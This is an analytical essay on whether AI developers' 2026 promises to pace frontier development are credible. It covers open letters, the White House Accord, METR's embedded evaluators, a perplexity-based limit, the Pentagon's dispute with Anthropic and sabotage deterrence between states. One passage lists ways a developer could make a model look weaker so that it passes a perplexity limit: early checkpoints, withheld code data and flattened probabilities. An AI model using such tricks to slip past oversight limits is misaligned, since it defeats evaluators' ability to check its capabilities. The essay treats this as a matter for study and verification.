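A developer that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, so in the second half of 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for everyone to slow down together. Such a call carries little risk for the speaker, who has to act only if the others agree and can blame them if they don't. Its value as evidence of the speaker's intentions depends on what the speaker promised to do regardless of the others.

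### What the companies promised

On 28 July more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) names Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter author thezvi, reports that a day later 1,224 people had signed and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted a way to slow down in case it became necessary, but the letter did not commit any company to doing so. Signing was easy for people whose employers approved,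 but the letter shows that senior staff at four rival companies worried that a slowdown might be needed.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. AI had begun to help build its own successors, he wrote, and a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

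- Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and his three steps include no figure for the rate of progress that outsiders could hold Anthropic to.

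Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If withholding capabilities counts as pacing, a developer could train at full speed, use the results internally and still claim to be pacing itself.

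President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the six as the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. The signatories promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. These promises do not depend on what rivals or legislators do. In the text, most of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it.

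But none of the four promises concerns speed, and nobody can enforce them in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg praised the audits as a reason for more public confidence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

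OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closest to promising restraint regardless of what rivals did. In September he wrote on OpenAI's website that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which leaves OpenAI to decide when the need arises. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives figures on OpenAI's progress in training and proposes that all developers stop at a common limit until they can monitor their models better.

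*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed on 30 November with principles for a law, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise those steps over time. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

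| Offer | Promised regardless of rivals | Promised or proposed only if others join | Endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing | Nothing | An international effort to build tools for pacing |
| Amodei, September | Evaluators inside Anthropic | Common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Agreement with authoritarian governments |
| Altman, September | Evaluators inside OpenAI | Nothing specific | Pacing in general |
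| Musk, September | Nothing | Nothing | Amodei's argument |
| White House Accord, September | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Nothing | Shared standards, and perhaps a law later |
| Pachocki, September and November | Withholding further scaling "as needed", and publishing OpenAI's figures | A common limit on new models | Further limits later |

Apart from Pachocki's "as needed", every promise that doesn't depend on what rivals do concerns openness or oversight. When Anthropic sold shares to the public, it warned in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). American law makes a company liable for false statements in a prospectus, so this sentence deserves more weight than an essay does. Lawyers routinely write cautious disclaimers,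 and Anthropic might still slow down if others agreed to. But an investor or rival who took the September essay as a statement of Anthropic's own plans misread it.

### When an offer can change what a rival does

Suppose two laboratories each choose whether to slow down or race, without seeing the other's choice. Each cell gives laboratory A's payoff, and the numbers are invented.

| | B paces | B races |
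|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 2 | 1 |

B faces the same payoffs. If A thinks B will pace with probability *p*, pacing earns A 3*p* on average and racing earns it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pacing is at least as good when *p* is one half or more. Two laboratories that would both prefer to pace may therefore race out of mistrust, and a believable statement from either can prevent this. For example, A races if it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B will pace, but paces if B's announcement raises that estimate to 60 per cent.

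If racing alone instead yields 4, perhaps because a laboratory that gets ahead can keep most of the market, then racing earns A 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than pacing earns. A races even if it is certain that B will pace, so nothing B says changes A's choice. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the industry this way, with no laboratory able to risk slowing down alone.

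The offer itself does not show which payoffs a laboratory has, because laboratories with different payoffs would make the same offer. A laboratory that gets 2 from racing alone wants its rival to believe the offer, because both then slow down and it gets 3 instead of 1. A laboratory that gets 4 from racing alone also wants to be believed, because its rival then slows down and it gets 4 instead of 1. Amodei's warnings suggest that he thinks racing alone is worth little, since a runaway model would harm the company that built it. But a laboratory that meant to cheat would also have good reason to issue the same warnings.

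A penalty for racing while a rival paces can make a believable statement matter again. A penalty of 2 is enough, because it cuts a laboratory's payoff from cheating from 4 to 2. If outsiders detect only half of such breaches, the penalty must be 4 to have the same effect. More rivals make agreement harder, as they do for pledges with an exception for careless competitors. With five rivals who choose independently, a laboratory must think each about 87 per cent likely to pace to be half sure that all of them will.

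### Which game states are playing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar choice facing two states that could develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in almost all economically relevant work. Each state decides once whether to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both, but a win by a pausing state carries no such risk. The paper bases the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers.

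The main variable, *C*, is how bad the catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. For two evenly matched states, with a prize that goes entirely to the winner and little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the paper's formulas give two thresholds:

| Value of *C* | What happens | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both states race | Preemption |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause | Trust |
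| Above about 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does | Safe Harmony |

The middle row works like the game in which racing alone yields 2, so assurances between states can matter there, but not in the top row. If the uncertainty doubles, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that is unsure of winning gains less by sprinting.

A large lead changes the result again. Suppose the leading state would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and the catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. The leader then pauses, because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion, and it is a reason to scrutinise the laggard's promises most closely.

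They do not establish which of these situations the United States and China are in. They write that the space for a moratorium "currently appears limited" but may be growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls, summits and new government safety institutes. That evidence shows rising concern, but it cannot show whether a government thinks a catastrophe would be as bad as victory is good or nine times worse, and which situation applies depends on that ratio. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper also assumes a single choice, which leaves out other things real governments could do, such as slowing down in small steps and watching whether the other side follows.

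### Evaluators inside the company

In the game, a penalty for cheating works only if somebody detects it. Amodei's evaluators are meant to detect it. He wrote that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

Six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, have started work at Anthropic. The company announced on 15 October that they had office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks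 about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share such details when the need is strong enough. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the information available to the six.

METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, so a company that redacted bad news as trade secrets would risk a public complaint from the people who had read it.

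SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report but, unlike METR, needs the company's approval to publish. A favourable review from SecureBio would be weaker evidence than one from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one. Evaluators in an intermediate tier can publish without approval but have less access than METR.

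Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the negotiations over the terms said Anthropic had since become more open. METR had asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and disclosure of the limits on its access.

The evaluators' independence also depends on who pays them and who can dismiss them. Anthropic says evaluators must hold no stake in the company and must not depend on it financially or operationally, Clubic reports. CNA does not report who pays for METR's team or who could end its stay. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot dismiss examiners for an unwelcome finding because they work for the regulator, whereas Anthropic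 chose METR and invited its team in voluntarily. A fixed term that neither side could cut short would make the promise more credible.

Six people can also read only a limited amount. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the company's internal documents and would miss things. Krell may have a commercial interest in saying this, since his firm is in the security business, but the small size of the group supports his point.

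For a rival deciding whether to slow down, the gaps in disclosure matter more than the number of staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats information about its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and a promise about pace would concern that information. METR could confirm that the company had stayed within an agreed limit without publishing the figures, but Anthropic has not yet promised to keep to any particular speed.

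### A limit based on perplexity

Pachocki's proposal would supply a number based on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts the next token in text it has not seen before. Lower scores mean better predictions. The log-perplexity is the average natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, with the sign reversed. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity. For example, if a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its log-perplexity is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as though it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

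The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports OpenAI's log-perplexity scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Strong abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more such jumps between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37 per cent at GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent at 0.76, and would reach about 50 per cent between 0.70 and 0.68.

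Pachocki argues for the measure because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Tests can only look for abilities that somebody has thought of, whereas a limit on the score would also hold back abilities that nobody has. Developers would stop at the limit until they reached a milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. But a rival could not yet accept the offer, because its terms are incomplete. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), relaying Reuters, adds that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

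Outsiders would also struggle to measure the score. They would need the probabilities produced by the base model, the version before a company trains it to be useful, and developers rarely give outsiders access to that. They would also need the test text, which for OpenAI is a snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Few people can repeat the test while the text is private, but publishing it could put it in other models' training data.

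Microsoft showed that a comparison is possible when, with OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same text. It reported a score of 0.819, which its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, put in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison worked because the two companies use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If two models predicted a 400-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 80, but one split it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their losses per token would be 0.8 and 1.0. A limit of 0.9 would then stop one model and allow the other. Raschka explains that dividing the loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens makes such scores more comparable, and here both models would score 0.29 bits per byte. Outsiders would still have to trust Microsoft's report, because it tested its own model.

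Developers want a low loss on a leaderboard, but a limit would give a developer that wanted to continue a new reason to make its model look worse than it is. It could submit an early version of the model. It could also leave most code out of the first stage of training, so that the model does poorly on a test made of code, and teach it to program afterwards. Or it could flatten the model's probabilities. Lowering the right token's probability from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, raises the loss on that token from 0.22 to 0.51, while the model still ranks the tokens in the same order.

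Evaluators embedded in the company could catch much of this. With access to the training records and the model itself, METR's staff could choose which version to test, undo the flattening and use several kinds of fresh text. The measure is therefore much more useful with embedded evaluators.

The largest gap is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, and no inspection would close it. Pachocki admits, in a passage quoted by Mint's *Explained*, that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves a model without lowering its perplexity. According to thezvi, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in between, including its reasoning models. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements, which any workable limit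 would have to do.

OpenAI still did more than talk by publishing the figures, which Pachocki acknowledged give competitors a clearer view of the company's position. METR staff praised OpenAI for releasing them. Anthropic had not published equivalent figures by then. The policy lawyer Nathan Calvin suspected that they were in the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic, though he had no inside knowledge. thezvi suggested that securities law might be preventing Anthropic from publishing them, since it was in a quiet period after its share sale until 14 December.

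### Who would gain from a limit

Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slowdown when his company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader may want everyone to slow down because that would preserve its lead. Amodei gave this suspicion some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If Anthropic expected to lose nothing by pacing, its willingness to do so reveals little about how much it would give up for safety.

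Whether a limit protects the leader depends on its form. OpenAI has had a model at about 0.76, and Microsoft reports 0.819. A rule that no developer may lower its score by more than 0.02 a year would keep Microsoft behind for as long as both followed it. A ban on new models below 0.80 would be worse for Microsoft, because OpenAI could keep the model it already had. But a common floor of 0.75 would stop OpenAI almost at once and let Microsoft close nearly the whole gap. Amodei's proposal to limit the rate of progress looks more like the first rule, which would protect the leader. Pachocki's common limit could hurt or help OpenAI, depending on a number he has not named.

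Amodei's defenders can point out that he asks for legislation, which would take the decision out of his hands, and that Anthropic let evaluators in before any rival had to. Altman and Musk also supported his call, even though freezing the current ranking would leave their companies behind Anthropic. Their support makes it harder to believe that the proposal serves only the leader, but it is limited evidence because followers have a selfish reason to want the leader to slow down, and neither man agreed to a specific limit.

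The suspicion also applies to countries. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and stop Chinese companies from copying American models while the two governments discuss safety. He argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. An official in Beijing could reasonably read his position as an offer to slow down once China can no longer catch up.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a different complaint, that Anthropic speeds up the race by trying to lead it. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, but argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices with more force. He also concedes that this works to some extent from behind. Anthropic could therefore give up some of its lead without abandoning its strategy, and a limit that its next model would reach before any rival's would be a convincing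 way to do it.

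## Governments' pressure on developers to release or withhold models

A developer can promise to withhold a model or offer to slow down, but it can follow through only if it controls what happens to its models. In 2026 the US government twice tried to take that control away from Anthropic. In February it demanded that the company provide Claude without its remaining limits on military use, and in June it ordered the company to cut off foreigners' access to two models it had just released.

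### What the Pentagon demanded

From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a version of Claude made for national security work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use the model for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department accepted these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

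That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the department insisted on a right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be trusted with lethal force, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

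The department objected to a supplier having any say. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception. A commander would have good reason to dislike that arrangement. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, defends the government mainly on the ground that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

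On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei announced on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

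| Measure threatened on 24 February | What the government did | What the courts have ruled |
|---|---|---|
| Label Anthropic a supply chain risk | Applied the label on 3 March under two separate laws | A California court struck down one label in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September |
| Bar Anthropic from other federal agencies | Trump ordered the ban on 27 February, with a phase-out of six months for some agencies | The California court found the ban unlawful |
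| Bar military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Hegseth announced the ban on 27 February | The California court found that he had no authority for it |
| Compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits | Nothing | No ruling |

### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law before her defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and government lawyers had stopped relying on the claim that it could. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising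 them in public. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second label, giving less weight to the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" than to the military's freedom to choose its AI suppliers in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft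 Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

For now, the department may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but other agencies may use it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

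### Threats that pointed in opposite directions

The government threatened either to exclude Anthropic because its software was too risky to use or to force the company to supply it because it was too important to lose. Lin treated the contradiction as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. A government could hold both views, since an essential supplier that might refuse an order is a risk. But the remedies still conflict, because officials who expected Anthropic to sabotage its software would not compel it to supply more.

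Officials' later actions also fit badly with their stated reason. In a memorandum of 2 March, written one business day after Hegseth had announced the result, Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March he emailed Amodei a draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here". In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and four days after the department won its appeal Amodei joined Trump in signing the White House Accord. These actions make the government's account of the danger hard to believe, but they don't make its threats less credible, because either measure would have hurt Anthropic whether or not officials believed their stated reason for it.

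Carrying out the threats did the government fairly little harm. It lost a model whose capabilities Hegseth had called "exquisite", but it gave itself six months to replace the model and had other suppliers, including OpenAI, which announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Contractors bore much of the disruption. Their trade associations told Lin of cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and feared that the government might treat their members as it had treated Anthropic. A threat is easy to believe when carrying it out would do little harm to the side making it, so Anthropic probably took Hegseth seriously and refused anyway. Because the government had little to lose, its willingness to go ahead is weak evidence of how much it needed the two uses that Anthropic had ruled out.

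The ban on contractors did damage even though it had no legal force. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) records that a government lawyer agreed that this part of Hegseth's announcement had "absolutely no legal effect at all". Asked why Hegseth had made it, the lawyer replied, "I don't know." By then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, alarmed by the government's measures, and some had ended their contracts. Customers could not know in early March which measures would survive in court, and a company that depends on military work may drop a supplier over even a small chance of losing that work, so a government can hurt a developer just by making an announcement.

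Schelling's point that a threat needs a matching assurance also applies here. Anthropic had reason to yield only if yielding would have protected it. The government later argued in a court filing that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have protected the company. But lawyers wrote that argument months later, and Hegseth had offered a plain bargain in February, so Anthropic could probably have avoided the label by signing. Still, the filing gives the next developer that receives such an ultimatum less reason to comply.

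### Whether a bluffer would have held out

Anthropic told the court that it had expected several hundred million dollars of annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, and billions within five years. It said its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars" if all the measures stood. Anthropic had to show serious harm to win an injunction, so it had a motive to choose high estimates. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began, though Lin attributed this to her order, which had blocked most of the damage.

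The company's gains are harder to measure. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did 149 former judges, and the company could present itself to recruits and cautious customers as having stood up to the Pentagon.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the reputation was worth $1 billion to Anthropic and the full set of measures would cost it $3 billion. A company that cared only about money would refuse the Pentagon if it thought the measures had less than a one-in-three chance of taking full effect. A company that also valued the two limits at $1.4 billion would refuse if it thought the chance was below 80 per cent. Refusal distinguishes the two companies only if the chance lies between those figures. The threat's legal weakness matters because it lowers that chance. Anthropic's lawyers could see in February that no law let Hegseth forbid contractors to do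 business with the company. If they expected a court to block most of the measures, Anthropic might have refused even if it cared only about money.

Yielding would have harmed Anthropic too. The withdrawal of its pledge to pause took effect on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. If it had abandoned a second well-known commitment three days later, it might have lost staff and much of its reputation for caution. These events also suggest that restraint is not a single trait, since in one week Anthropic gave up a promise that could have stopped its main business but kept one that endangered its sales to the government.

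Anthropic's conduct after the punishment is better evidence than its refusal on the day. When Michael wrote that a deal was close, the company had just seen that the government would act, and it could have ended the dispute by dropping two clauses, but it did not. The Information published what it described as a memorandum that Amodei had sent to employees on 27 February, which said the company had "held our red lines with integrity" and dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". This private account matched his public one, although he was criticising a competitor and a chief executive who writes to his whole staff must expect a leak.

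Since Lin's first order in March, Anthropic's main continuing loss has been the Pentagon's own business. The agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year, which is about 0.3 per cent of the $30 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in April. The company's refusal is good evidence that it was willing to risk a large loss for these limits for several weeks in the spring, but its persistence since then is much weaker evidence because the continuing loss has been small.

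Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use, so the department could have signed the contract and broken its limits with little chance of discovery. The department's refusal to sign suggests that it objected on principle to a supplier setting conditions, and perhaps that it expected its own lawyers to enforce any clause it accepted.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

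On 12 June, days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* identifies the Commerce Department as the source of the order, which rested on the government's power to control exports.

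Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that the government was worried about the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Outsiders cannot test a model against that standard, and other developers could not use it to work out what would keep their own models on sale. A published threshold, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around the safeguards, would have been far more informative to both groups.

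A group of American organisations with separate government approval regained access to Mythos 5 earlier. For part of June, officials therefore had a veto over who could use one of the strongest cyber-capable models, a decision Anthropic had made alone when it picked its partners in April. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

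The government was fighting Anthropic in two courts at the time, so an observer might suspect that the order was another punishment. The letter that about 100 people signed in June claimed that competitors' models could do the same things, yet the order named only Anthropic's, which gives the suspicion some support. But Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic itself had engaged, thought the safeguards did have a flaw, and the government lifted the controls quickly once the two sides had worked on the problem. Genuine worry about cybersecurity seems the more likely explanation. Because Anthropic and its customers, rather than the government, bore nearly all the losses, the order would be a clearer signal of that worry if the government had published its reasons.

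### What is left of a developer's promise

When an American developer promises to withhold a model, a rival state has to judge both whether the developer is sincere and whether the American government will obtain the model anyway. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the developer is sincere and a 30 per cent chance that Washington will obtain the model. If the two are independent, the promise has a 63 per cent chance of holding, and even proof of the developer's sincerity would raise that only to 70 per cent. The government's threat to use the Defense Production Act made such a calculation reasonable, even though it never carried out the threat.

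The U.S. government may not need to compel developers to share models they withhold from the public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, began deploying Mythos in April, while Anthropic was withholding it from the public. That may be sensible, since the agency also helps to defend American networks. But to the Chinese government, it looks as if an American spy agency has a powerful tool for breaking into computers that Chinese companies lack. Withholding a model from the public can therefore alarm a government that fears the United States, even if it reassures people who fear criminals.

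If a government orders every developer to withhold a certain kind of model, outsiders cannot tell which developers would have withheld it voluntarily. This loss of information may be worth accepting, because a legal ban can stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model when others would bear most of the harm. But the ban has to rest on tests that outsiders trust, or they will be relying on a government's unexplained judgement instead of a company's.

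Developers could try to build limits into their models that a government cannot easily remove. A contract binds only a customer that chooses to honour it, whereas a model trained to refuse certain tasks is harder to redirect, and Anthropic cannot alter a copy once the Pentagon has installed it. Trained refusals are therefore a more credible commitment than contract terms, but the appeals court counted them against Anthropic. The majority wrote that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude that prevent the model from performing tasks", and found it reasonable to fear that it would also block uses the Pentagon considered necessary. If the ruling stands, a developer that builds in a limit more firmly will give the Pentagon a stronger case for excluding it.

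Other developers may respond by promising less. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its petition for a rehearing, argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A company that wants military contracts now has reason to leave its limits vague or drop them before negotiations begin. Fewer companies will probably state firm limits, but those that do will be easier to believe because they know what happened to Anthropic. Public warnings also carry a risk, because a developer that argues convincingly that its models are dangerous strengthens the case for the state to take control of them. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI in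 its brief against a rehearing.

Washington could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran on platforms that Anthropic controlled. No government can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, since anyone may have a copy. This limits what Beijing could promise about Chinese companies such as Moonshot, which publish their weights. If Beijing promised to end such releases, foreigners could check at the next launch whether it had kept its word, but its motive would be harder to judge. A state might stop publication because it feared misuse or because it wanted to keep its best models for itself, and in either case its own agencies could go on using them.

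## Threats to sabotage a rival state's AI projects

Washington could order Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but the United States and China have no such power over each other's companies. A state that fears a foreign AI project can negotiate, try to finish first, or threaten to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that the prospect of sabotage already deters the great powers from acting against one another. They named this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

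### Why a state would sabotage a rival

A state that alone had superintelligence might be able to find every hidden missile submarine or shoot down every incoming missile, and so escape nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a strategic monopoly. If the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project whether it expects the state to keep control or lose it, and a state that foresees the sabotage has less reason to start the project. Most such sabotage would be preventive rather than pre-emptive.

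*Superintelligence Strategy* warns most strongly of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Its example is an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and runs as 10,000 copies. Even if that made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the gap between states will grow so large. They argue that China is only about six months behind the United States, and that it could probably steal an American model or protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep its deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a short lead can become a huge one once a state automates its research. At ten times the usual speed, six months of research would produce five years of ordinary progress.

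Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible attacks by severity, from spying to open war. The last column of the table describes how each would work as a signal.

| Rung | What the threatening state does | What the target can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Gathers information about the project | Usually nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly degrades the project or steals the model | Perhaps nothing, if the damage looks like an ordinary fault |
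| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disrupts data centres or their power | That somebody objects, though perhaps not who |
| Physical attack | Destroys data centres or power plants | That the attacker will risk war |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centres, or threatens assets unrelated to AI | That the dispute is no longer only about AI |

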